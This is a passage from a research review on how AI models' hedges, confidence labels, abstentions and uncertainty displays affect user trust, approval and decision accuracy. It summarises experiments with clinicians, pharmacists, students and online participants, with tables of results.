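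| Nguyen and Do | 79 | A hesitant wrong answer, or an assertive one | – | Right answers down 15 points (n.s.) |
| Sohn and colleagues | 6 | "I'm not sure", or no hedge | – | Acceptance down 8 points; source checks up 40 points |

Both experiments that compared answers expressing first-person doubt with answers that didn't mention confidence found that doubt lowered approval, by between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation. Effects of this size are easy to miss in a small study. They could still matter to a company with many users if they influenced which assistant people chose, but participants in these experiments had no rival assistant to switch to.

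The results for decisions vary more, because they depend on how often the AI is right. The loss of approval doesn't seem to depend on accuracy in the same way, since it appeared both with a system that was wrong half the time and with one whose answers may all have been right.

### What people would pay

None of these experiments asked people to choose between two assistants or to spend money on one, though researchers already have methods for this. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized AI models, participants talked to four assistants and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone whose bid covered its running cost got access at that cost, and everyone else paid nothing.

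This procedure rewards honest bids because the bid doesn't affect the price. Suppose an assistant is worth £3 a week to someone. If the price is £2, a bid of £1 would make them miss a good deal. If the price is £4, a bid of £5 would make them pay more than the assistant is worth to them. A bid of £3 avoids both mistakes. An exaggerated bid can cost a person money, unlike an exaggerated rating.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used a similar auction to study how people respond to an AI's mistakes. Participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task and earn 50 cents if they succeeded. Someone who bids 25 cents must think they have at least about an even chance of succeeding with the tool. These bids measure how useful people expect an AI to be for a particular task, while the subscription bids also reflect whether they enjoy using it.

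Researchers could find out what users dislike about hedges by comparing bids for a subscription with bids for help with a task. If hedging lowered only the subscription bids, users would be put off by the assistant's manner but still think it useful. If it lowered both, they would have concluded that the assistant was less able. Measures of trust intention can't separate these two reactions.

Such an experiment could be small. If first-person hedges lowered bids by a third of a standard deviation, the same amount they lowered trust intention, about 140 people in each of two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a drop of one percentage point in monthly renewals would take roughly 15,000 accounts per group.

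Bids made after a single conversation would still measure first impressions, which may not last. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should I Trust This?* that labels and other signs of an AI's confidence slightly changed people's opinions of it, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

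## Whether hedges help users reject wrong answers without losing right ones

Users might tolerate an assistant that hedges if it helped them make better decisions. How much hedges help depends largely on their precision, the share of hedged answers that are wrong.

### One hundred answers, 20 of them wrong

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A user accepts every unhedged answer and rejects half of the hedged ones. After each rejection, the user looks for another answer and finds the right one half of the time. If the assistant never hedged, the user would end up with 80 right answers.

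The table's realistic hedging rates come from *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how often language models hedge without being asked. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

| Where the hedges fall | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Precision | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers thrown away | Right answers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
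| Mostly on wrong answers | 16 | 4 | 80% | 8 | 2 | 83 |
| At the models' own rates | 5 | 9 | 36% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 79 |
| At random | 4 | 16 | 20% | 2 | 8 | 77 |

The models were more than twice as likely to hedge a wrong answer as a right one, yet hedging at those rates still leaves this user slightly worse off. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one for this user, so most of the hedged answers are right. In the study, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but the models were wrong about 44% of the time overall. If an assistant got only five answers in 100 wrong and hedged at the same rates, about 10% of its hedged answers would be wrong. As assistants become more accurate, they have to get better at choosing which answers to hedge to keep their hedges equally useful.

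The user's alternatives matter as much as precision. Rejecting a hedged answer improves accuracy only if its replacement is more likely to be right. Suppose the user looks up every hedged answer and finds the right one 90% of the time. The three rows then end with 87, 82 and 81 right answers, so even random hedges help a little. But the user gains only one right answer per ten look-ups when hedges are random, compared with seven when they are well placed.

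This is why even randomly placed hedges could help in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people did better without the AI. Doubting the AI didn't help Steyvers and colleagues' participants because they rarely had a better answer.

### Well-placed and misplaced hedges in a puzzle

Poelitz and colleagues compared hedges of different precision on the same moves in their puzzle task. They assigned each of 210 adults in the United Kingdom to one of five versions, with 41 to 43 people in each. Participants took the role of a person who can see a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place, usually without seeing the AI's board. They read a recorded conversation up to one of the AI's replies, then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a more specific instruction. The AI had picked the right piece in 36% of the moves.

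| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 |
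| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83 |

People who saw only the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description led people to reject many more wrong moves but barely changed how often they rejected right ones, and it didn't make the AI sound less sure. Giving users something they can check before adding any hedges might therefore help an assistant keep their approval.

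The well-placed hedges appeared on 36 moves, all of them wrong. Acceptance of these moves fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedges added, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.014 after correction for multiple tests). Acceptance of right moves, none of which carried a hedge, fell from 79% to 74%, which could easily be chance.

The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty appeared on 42 moves, of which 29 were wrong, so their precision was 69%. Because 64% of all the moves were wrong, hedges placed at random would have been nearly as precise. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for the wrong moves with hedges, a drop that could be due to chance, and from 87% to 49% for the right moves with hedges.

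At these rates, the hedges would lead someone who judged all 42 moves to reject about five more wrong moves and five more right ones. The drop in acceptance of right moves is based on only 13 moves, and the researchers didn't test it statistically. The evidence for the overall comparison is stronger. People accepted right moves 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones with well-placed hedges, compared with 10 points for the model's own hedges, a statistically significant difference.

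The misplaced hedges may have done so much harm because participants could already judge many moves from the description. Without hedges, they accepted 87% of the right moves in question, so adding hedges mostly led them to reject moves they would otherwise have correctly accepted.

Another experiment in the study helps explain why the model hedged in the wrong places. When the researchers filled the board with pieces that looked like the target, errors rose sharply, but the model's stated uncertainty barely changed. It often came to believe that a look-alike was the target, and was almost as sure of that piece as it had been of the right one. Vague instructions made it much less certain. A model like this will hedge when a request is vague but sound confident when it has confused two similar things.

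### Caution that also costs good advice

A warning can make people follow an assistant less often without helping them choose when to follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes measuring these effects separately, because people can make worse decisions by relying on AI too much or too little, or by failing to tell good advice from bad.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people in the United States to answer two logic questions from a law school entrance test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. One group saw plain advice, and the others saw a reminder to verify it, highlights on uncertain words, or an argument that implied the answer without stating it. These are the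 results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

The highlights reduced overreliance by 18 percentage points, but people also followed right advice 14 points less often. The drop in following right advice could be due to chance, as could the smaller drop for implied answers. The evidence of underreliance is clearer in the bean task, where the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67% when the advice left out the final calculation. None of the changes significantly improved people's final answers in either task.

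The reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed on the logic questions (p = 0.04), even though it appeared on every answer and so didn't indicate which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the argument, which is enough to expose some errors in logic. But the evidence is weak, because this was one of 12 such comparisons and the ratio did not improve significantly on the bean task.

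Bo and colleagues found that all three changes made people rate the advice as less helpful, without a gain in accuracy to make up for it. Results may vary with the design, since *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* found that marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more.

### When the AI withholds an answer

If an assistant abstains on its wrong answers, users ought to be as accurate as they would be alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read cases of patients with severe breathing problems and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, and an AI predicted each condition separately.

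Some clinicians saw every prediction. Others saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers also withheld a few right predictions, to imitate a realistic system, so the precision of the abstentions was about 89%. These are the clinicians' decisions about the diseases for which the AI abstained or would have done so:

| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
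|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions, nearly all wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI was deferring | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstention removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Every clinician in that group had ticked a box confirming that, when the AI abstained, it might or might not have predicted the condition. Some may still have taken an abstention to mean the disease was absent. The predictions they could still see may also have drawn their attention to other diseases. A chatbot that answers part of a question and abstains on the rest could mislead users in the same way.

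Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only two among those who had. People may learn from experience what an abstention means, although the experienced group also included more physicians and differed in other ways.

### People rarely say "I don't know" when AI offers an answer

A user who rejects an answer and can't find a better one has to settle for not knowing. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how willing people are to do that. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen the questions to mislead it.

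In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined:

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
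| 3: reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people with AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it, so some must have missed questions they would have got right alone. Yet in the second experiment, the people with AI were more confident, averaging 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

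Financial incentives led people with access to the AI to ask it less often and get more questions right, but restored only a little of their willingness to decline to answer. Under the payment rules, answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. In the last experiment, the average person with AI would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for the average person without it.

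These results suggest that people strongly wanted an answer, which "I don't know" would not have given them. People who could ask the AI did so on about five of the six questions, and most then answered instead of declining. But the results don't show that people prefer confident answers to hedged ones, because the AI stated its answers without hedging, as in "The turtle … is grey". A hedged answer such as "Grey, but I'm not sure" would also have given people something to write down. It might have led more of them to decline, or made no difference.

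Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance can't have been sensible, because the AI was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered correctly, except on the hardest question. Any participant used to such assistants therefore had some reason to expect a right answer. No one has tested whether people would be as unwilling to decline after learning how often this AI was wrong.

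### When users would notice the improvement

Most of the gains from hedging would be hard for one person to notice. In the example of 100 answers, well-placed hedges raised the number of right answers from 80 to 83 for a user who finds the right answer elsewhere half of the time. If this user tried the assistant with and without hedges and later learned every right answer, they would need about 270 questions with each version for an 80% chance of ending up with more right answers from the hedging version. If they found the right answer elsewhere 90% of the time, the gain would be seven right answers per 100 instead of three, and about 50 questions with each version would be enough.

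The puzzle study found a larger effect. People accepted a right move or did not accept a wrong one about 56% of the time with the description alone, and about 67% of the time with the description plus well-placed hedges. One person would need about 35 moves with each version to have the same chance of seeing a better record with the hedges. But the researchers could place those hedges well only because they knew which moves were wrong.

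Real users would probably take longer, because people are slow to learn how accurate a system is. In experiments by Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), reported in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, students classified ships with an automated aid and got feedback after every decision. Over 120 to 160 decisions, their estimates of the aid's accuracy moved slowly towards the true value but never fully reached it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), participants thought a system was becoming more accurate when it wasn't.

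*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found no evidence that frequent refusals changed how accurate people thought a system's definite answers were. An assistant that withheld its worst guesses might therefore gain no extra trust in the answers it did give.

Users can notice a good hedge much sooner if they check the answer and find a mistake. With the well-placed hedges in the example, four in five checks would find one. At the models' own rates, only about one in three would, and the rest would confirm the assistant's answer. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms can make operators trust an alarm less and respond to it more slowly or less often. Users may react to unnecessary hedges in the same way. They are therefore most likely to see the benefit of hedges that are usually justified and appear on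 answers they can check quickly.

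## What changes once users learn whether the answer was right

A confident assistant may please users at first but disappoint them when they check its answers and find mistakes. If the disappointment outweighs the early advantage, an assistant that hedges when it is unsure could end up with more approval than one that always sounds sure. Psychologists tested this idea on witnesses and human advisers before anyone tested it on AI.

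### Advisers who turn out to be wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, ran two experiments with college students. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. Once they learned that both witnesses had been mistaken about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it suggested that the confident witness could feel sure and be wrong.

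MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) asked people to choose between two opposing witnesses and found that whom they believed depended on whether a witness's confidence had matched the facts, not on confidence or accuracy alone. Children may judge differently. In the four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds took account of confidence and accuracy, but only adults discredited people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

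In the first study in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of people in photographs and could win prize money for accuracy. For each photograph, a fictional adviser gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged either 95% or 30%. The adviser was either right on all of the first five photographs or wrong on all five, and participants learned the true weight after each one. A second study, with 377 people, repeated this and added a group that got no feedback.

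Participants then rated the adviser on six qualities, including competence and trustworthiness. These are the averages on a scale from 1 to 5, with an asterisk where confidence made a statistically significant difference:

| Feedback | The adviser was | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free (first study) | Right | 4.00 | 3.67* |
| Free (first study) | Wrong | 2.23 | 2.84* |
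| Free (second study) | Right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Free (second study) | Wrong | 2.39 | 2.98* |
| None (second study) | Right or wrong | 3.54 | 3.20* |

When participants got free feedback, confidence lowered a wrong adviser's score by about 0.6 points and raised a right adviser's by 0.3 points or less. Accuracy mattered much more, with right advisers scoring on average at least 1.3 points higher than wrong ones. Without feedback, participants couldn't tell right advisers from wrong ones and preferred the confident ones.

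Participants rated an adviser lower for being confidently wrong, but they did not clearly follow that adviser less. With free feedback, they moved about 80% of the way towards the estimates of an adviser who was right and about 50% of the way towards those of an adviser who was wrong. The adviser's confidence made no significant difference to either figure.

Price and Stone's students also saw how each stock turned out, yet they preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues point out that both of those advisers predicted the same direction for every stock and were right on 18 of the 24, so an adviser who said 80% where the other said 65% was closer to the outcome three times out of four. The students also apparently had no money at stake, which gave them less reason to keep track. Many AI assistants probably resemble Price and Stone's overconfident adviser more than Sah's, because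 they are right most of the time and sound a little too sure. Users may never notice this overconfidence, even when they see every result.

### When checking costs something

In Sah and colleagues' second study, another 126 people could buy feedback on their adviser for one lottery ticket per photograph. Even a perfect estimate earned only two tickets. About 44% bought feedback at least once. People with a confident adviser bought it less often, for an average of 0.63 of the five photographs, compared with 1.58 for people with an unsure adviser.

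People who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimates and 42% of the way towards an unsure one's. People who bought it moved about as far towards the confident adviser's estimates (67%) as towards the unsure one's (68%). Buyers may have been more careful to begin with, so the feedback may not explain the difference between the two groups.

Ratings and behaviour again differed. People in this group followed confident advisers more but did not rate them significantly higher. A company that looked only at satisfaction scores would miss this effect.

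These results suggest that users can miss errors that would discredit a confident adviser because they check its answers less often. At the rates in the study, users would check a confident adviser 13% of the time and an unsure one 32%. They would therefore catch an unsure adviser's mistakes about two and a half times as often, which could cancel out their milder reaction to each one. Kim and colleagues' experiment gave a hint of the same problem for AI, since people who saw "I'm not sure" on some answers seemed to become warier of the others too.

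### Confidence in manner rather than words

Some people keep their reputation despite being wrong repeatedly. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, suspected that this happens when people show confidence through voice and posture, because these contain no explicit claim that others can later cite against them. They asked 444 people online to choose a partner for guessing emotions from photographs of faces. A better joint score improved the participants' chances of winning $50.

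Half of the participants read what two candidates had written about a practice round. One was confident of having done "excellent", and the other said, "I probably scored below average". The remaining participants saw videos in which the candidates talked about themselves, for example where they were from. The confident one sat back with his arms spread and spoke boldly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average. The ratings show how much people wanted to work with each candidate, from 1 to 6, before and after this news:

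| How candidates showed confidence | Confident candidate | Cautious candidate | Chose the confident candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In writing | 4.39, then 2.80 | 3.19, then 3.19 | 68%, then 40% |
| In voice and posture | 4.12, then 2.82 | 3.07, then 2.45 | 69%, then 67% |

The confident candidate lost a lot of support on video and only slightly more in writing. The cautious candidate lost nothing when he had written that he had probably done badly and this proved true, but he lost 0.62 points when he had only looked timid on video. This gap accounts for about two thirds of the difference between writing and video, and for a similar share in a replication with 201 people.

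This is encouraging for an assistant that hedges on an answer that turns out to be wrong. It also suggests that an assistant could escape blame by sounding fluent and thorough without saying how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in an AI's answers, but a long explanation doesn't state a level of confidence that could later be proved wrong.

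However, the candidates on video were talking about their lives rather than the test they had failed, whereas an assistant's fluent manner accompanies the claim that turns out to be wrong. In later experiments by Tenney and colleagues, a confident manner did hurt people's reputations when it clearly went with a claim that others could check. Confident prose about a drug's ingredients may be such a case, but these experiments didn't involve AI.

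### One chatbot answer, before and after the truth

The experiment by Warren and colleagues is the largest test of this question with chatbots. Four of its six authors worked on it at Meta, which has its own AI assistant. In June 2025, 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly each studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions gave a wrong answer, such as telling the user to water the snake plant every day.

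Some screenshots showed neither the chatbot's confidence nor its sources. Others listed sources, or indicated high or low confidence with a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about how much the sources agreed. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated the chatbot again.

Before learning whether the answer was right, people who saw high confidence rated its accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for people who saw low confidence, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the confidence shown affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

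The truth had a far bigger effect. Trust in a chatbot that had been right was 1.94 standard deviations higher than trust in one that had been wrong. On scales from 1 to 5, these are the results for the two kinds of answer:

| Measure | The answer was right | The answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change in trust | +0.45 | −1.42 |
| Change in overall impression | +0.43 | −1.85 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot | 3.58 | 1.76 |
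| Likelihood of recommending it | 3.32 | 1.60 |

The type of indicator, such as a percentage or a label, no longer made a significant difference to trust or overall impression, and it had no significant effect on whether people would use or recommend the chatbot. But this comparison combined high and low confidence within each type, so it doesn't show whether the level of confidence still mattered once people knew whether the answer was right.

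Warren and colleagues found that trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence. They suggest that people may judge a confident error especially harshly because it breaks the expectation that the confidence indicator created. Their interviewees had predicted this kind of reaction.

People who saw high confidence started with a better opinion of the answer, which explains part of their larger fall in trust. Their trust fell 0.15 points more than the other group's, and they had initially rated the answer's accuracy higher by the same amount. If their initial trust was also higher by a similar amount, then on average the confident chatbot only lost its advantage and ended up level with the other one.

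That average covers right and wrong answers, and the effect of confidence differed significantly between them. Warren and colleagues' discussion implies that it was larger for wrong answers. If so, the published averages and test results imply that trust in a chatbot that was wrong fell by roughly 0.2 points more when it had expressed high confidence. Starting 0.15 points higher would explain about three quarters of this difference, leaving an additional loss of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A fall of 1.42 points would also have taken many ratings close to the bottom of the scale, so a chatbot that started lower had less room to fall.

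The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that people punish errors, but only weak evidence that they punish confident errors more. Sah and colleagues found a much larger difference, but their advisers had made five errors in a row at about 95% or 30% confidence. People may not be able to judge from a single screenshot whether a chatbot's confidence is related to its accuracy. People reading the screenshot also had nothing at stake, unlike someone whose snake plant has just died from daily watering.

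### How long distrust lasts

Regular users see many answers, and a few confident errors could affect how they treat the rest. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), using a betting game of 60 questions. Participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, bet up to ten cents on whether the answer was right or wrong, and then found out. The questions were about made-up facts, so participants couldn't look up the answers.

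For one group, the AI's confidence was a good guide throughout. For a second group, the AI got questions 11 to 15 wrong while expressing 70% to 100% confidence, and then its confidence was a good guide again. The average bet was seven cents in the first group and five cents in the second. The second group also judged the AI's answers correctly less often, 78% of the time compared with 89%.

In a follow-up, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors. The bets in the table come from after the errors:

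| Confident errors in a row | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | $2.07 |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | $1.88 |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | $1.93 |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | $1.58 |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | $1.47 |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | $1.18 |

A single confident error had no clear effect. After five such errors, people were still betting about a fifth less than the control group in the last 20 questions, even though they had since seen at least 25 answers with reliable confidence. When the AI made confident errors only in maths or only in trivia, people bet less on both subjects, though the drop was larger for the subject with the errors.

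Five right answers given with 10% to 40% confidence harmed users' bets less than five confident errors did. Users who saw them still earned less afterward than the control group, averaging 4.2 cents per question compared with 5.2. Those who saw confident errors averaged 4.0. An assistant that expresses low confidence in right answers can therefore be nearly as hard to use as one that expresses high confidence in wrong answers.

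The game can't show how much of the damage came from the AI's confidence rather than its errors, because no group saw five wrong answers in a row at low confidence. The bets also don't measure approval. People could bet ten cents that the AI was wrong, so a low bet means they were unsure how to read the AI. The game took less than seven minutes on average, so its "long-term" effects span only a few minutes. Users of a real assistant might forget the errors by the next day, or might not return at all.

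A later experiment found that people can adjust to an overconfident AI. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour had the most dots in a short animation. The dots were evenly split, so participants could judge only by the AI's stated confidence. After each of 50 judgments, they learned whether the AI had been right, which it was half the time. When the AI was overconfident, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten judgments but only 19% in the last ten. Their overall accuracy rose from 55% to 87%.

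Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance a person gives it of being right, then

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)),

where *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is how strongly they respond to stated confidence. After each answer, both numbers shift in proportion to how surprised the person is by the result. The average participant began with *b* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69. Such a person takes 90% confidence to mean an 89% chance of being right, and 30% confidence to mean about 50%.

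In this model, a wrong answer given at 90% confidence is more surprising than one given at 30%, and lowers baseline trust nearly twice as much. A right answer given at 30% confidence raises baseline trust more than four times as much as one given at 90%. Hedging need not cause lasting distrust in the model, because people who see the results learn how reliable the hedged answers are. But the model covers only beliefs about accuracy, and people can know how to interpret an assistant's hedges and still find them annoying.

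The two experiments' results are compatible because the AIs behaved differently. Li and Steyvers' AI was overconfident in the same way throughout, so people could learn to accept only its most confident answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues' AI was reliable, then misleading, then reliable again, so people had no fixed rule to learn. Real assistants may be closer to this unpredictable case, since Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a model's phrases varies by subject.

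### Users who never find out

All these corrections depend on someone telling people the truth. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when nobody does. Students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. For some students it argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and for others it argued for the wrong one each time. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often it changed the student's mind:

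| Experiment | Told the right answers? | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a question the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: a question the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: a question the student was sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: a question the student was sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to whether students followed it. The third experiment is the strongest evidence, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned its 420 students to receive feedback or not. In that experiment, the AI also argued against correct answers that students were about 95% confident in. In the second experiment, students who had talked to the consistently wrong AI suspected that it made more mistakes, but they still followed it.

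The students who got feedback started with high trust in the AI and trusted it less once they saw errors, rather than slowly building up trust in a good AI. An assistant that hedges may therefore gain little from a good record until users see its rivals' mistakes. Jones and colleagues didn't vary how sure the AI sounded, so their experiments show how much feedback matters but not how it changes the reaction to hedges.

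Everyday users catch some errors. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, and 81% said they had come across false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days. But only 14 people said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did. The errors people notice are probably the ones that are easy to spot, such as a wrong fact about their own job.

Jones and colleagues list several reasons why other errors stay hidden. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting mistakes. The results of financial or dietary advice can take years to appear. A failed job application may have nothing to do with the assistant's advice, and some questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer. Users are therefore most likely to come to value an honest hedge on tasks like programming, where a mistake can stop the code from running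 within seconds. For advice on diet or savings, they could continue to favor a confident assistant for years.

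## Interface designs that show uncertainty

Users who never learn whether an answer was right can judge it only by what is on the screen. An assistant can state its doubts in sentences such as "I'm not sure", but a company can also design the interface to show them with a percentage, coloured words or a list of sources. The company can also delete the doubtful parts or have the assistant ask a question before it answers. These designs don't change the assistant's tone, so they might help users find errors without the loss of approval that first-person hedges cause.

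For *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang compared three displays. They gave 192 American adults eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, with answers from a small version of GPT-4o that were right half of the time. Everyone read the same text and could click on links or search the web. One group of 48 saw no marks. Another saw a bar showing how uncertain the whole answer was. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw red shading on single words, darker where the model was less sure. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group with no marks:

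| Measure | No marks | Whole-answer score | Marks on reasoning steps | Marks on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
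| Final answer was right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

No display made people significantly more accurate. One likely reason is that the model often assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. The researchers deliberately left this overconfidence in because real products have it too.

The displays also made no significant difference to how people rated the AI system afterwards. But with 48 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a loss of trust as large as the one Kim, Liao and colleagues found for "I'm not sure."

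### A score for the whole answer

The single score had the weakest effects. It made people slightly less confident in their own answers, but it didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the AI or looked elsewhere. Some took it as a cue to check, and one said, "At around 50%, I had to really dig". Others said they couldn't tell where the score came from.

Warren and colleagues found similar confusion when they interviewed eight American AI users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of chatbot answers with labels such as "85%". Some interviewees thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right or that matched the source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already "double-checked" and said, "I wouldn't need to do that". Most still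 preferred percentages to words such as "high", because a number seemed more exact.

How users read the number affects what they should do next. Suppose an answer about a drug makes 20 claims and is labeled "85%". Someone who reads this as the share of claims that are right expects three errors and has a reason to look for them. Someone who reads it as the chance that the whole answer is right thinks it probably has no errors. Someone who reads it as proof that the answer was checked doesn't check further. Eight interviews can't show how common each reading is, but a company could reduce some of the confusion by printing what the number means.

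Professionals who see a confidence display many times may benefit more from it. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) asked 30 American pharmacists to decide whether photographs of filled medicine bottles showed the right pills. An AI that was right 82% of the time advised them on 100 bottles. Half of the pharmacists also saw a chart of how sure the AI was. After each bottle, the pharmacists learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI.

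By the end, the pharmacists with the chart trusted the AI more (p = 0.04). That p-value comes from a test that looked only for an increase, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.07. Average trust over the whole session was 77 out of 100 with the chart and 70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

The ratings after each bottle help explain the extra trust. For 60 of the 100 bottles, the AI correctly approved the pills and the chart was solid green. Trust rose more after these bottles among pharmacists who saw the chart than among those who didn't. For another 22, the AI correctly rejected the wrong pills, but most of the charts showed mixed colours. Trust then fell among pharmacists who saw the chart and rose among those who didn't. The pharmacists seem to have marked the AI down for being unsure even when it was right. A display like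 this may raise trust mainly when the AI is sure and right most of the time. The researchers didn't analyse whether the chart helped pharmacists catch more dispensing errors.

### Marks on words and reasoning steps

Shading single words made people agree with the AI more, which a designer might not expect. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassures people about particular parts of the text, since the rest may look reliable if only a few words are red.

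The shading is also a poor guide to errors, because it is based on the probability the model gave each word as it generated the text. A word can get a low probability just because "often" and "usually" would both fit, and every word in a false sentence can get a high one. Some participants found the marks useful for deciding what to check, while others called them "visual noise". Similar marks reduced overreliance in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, so their effect evidently depends on factors such as the task and how much of the text is coloured.

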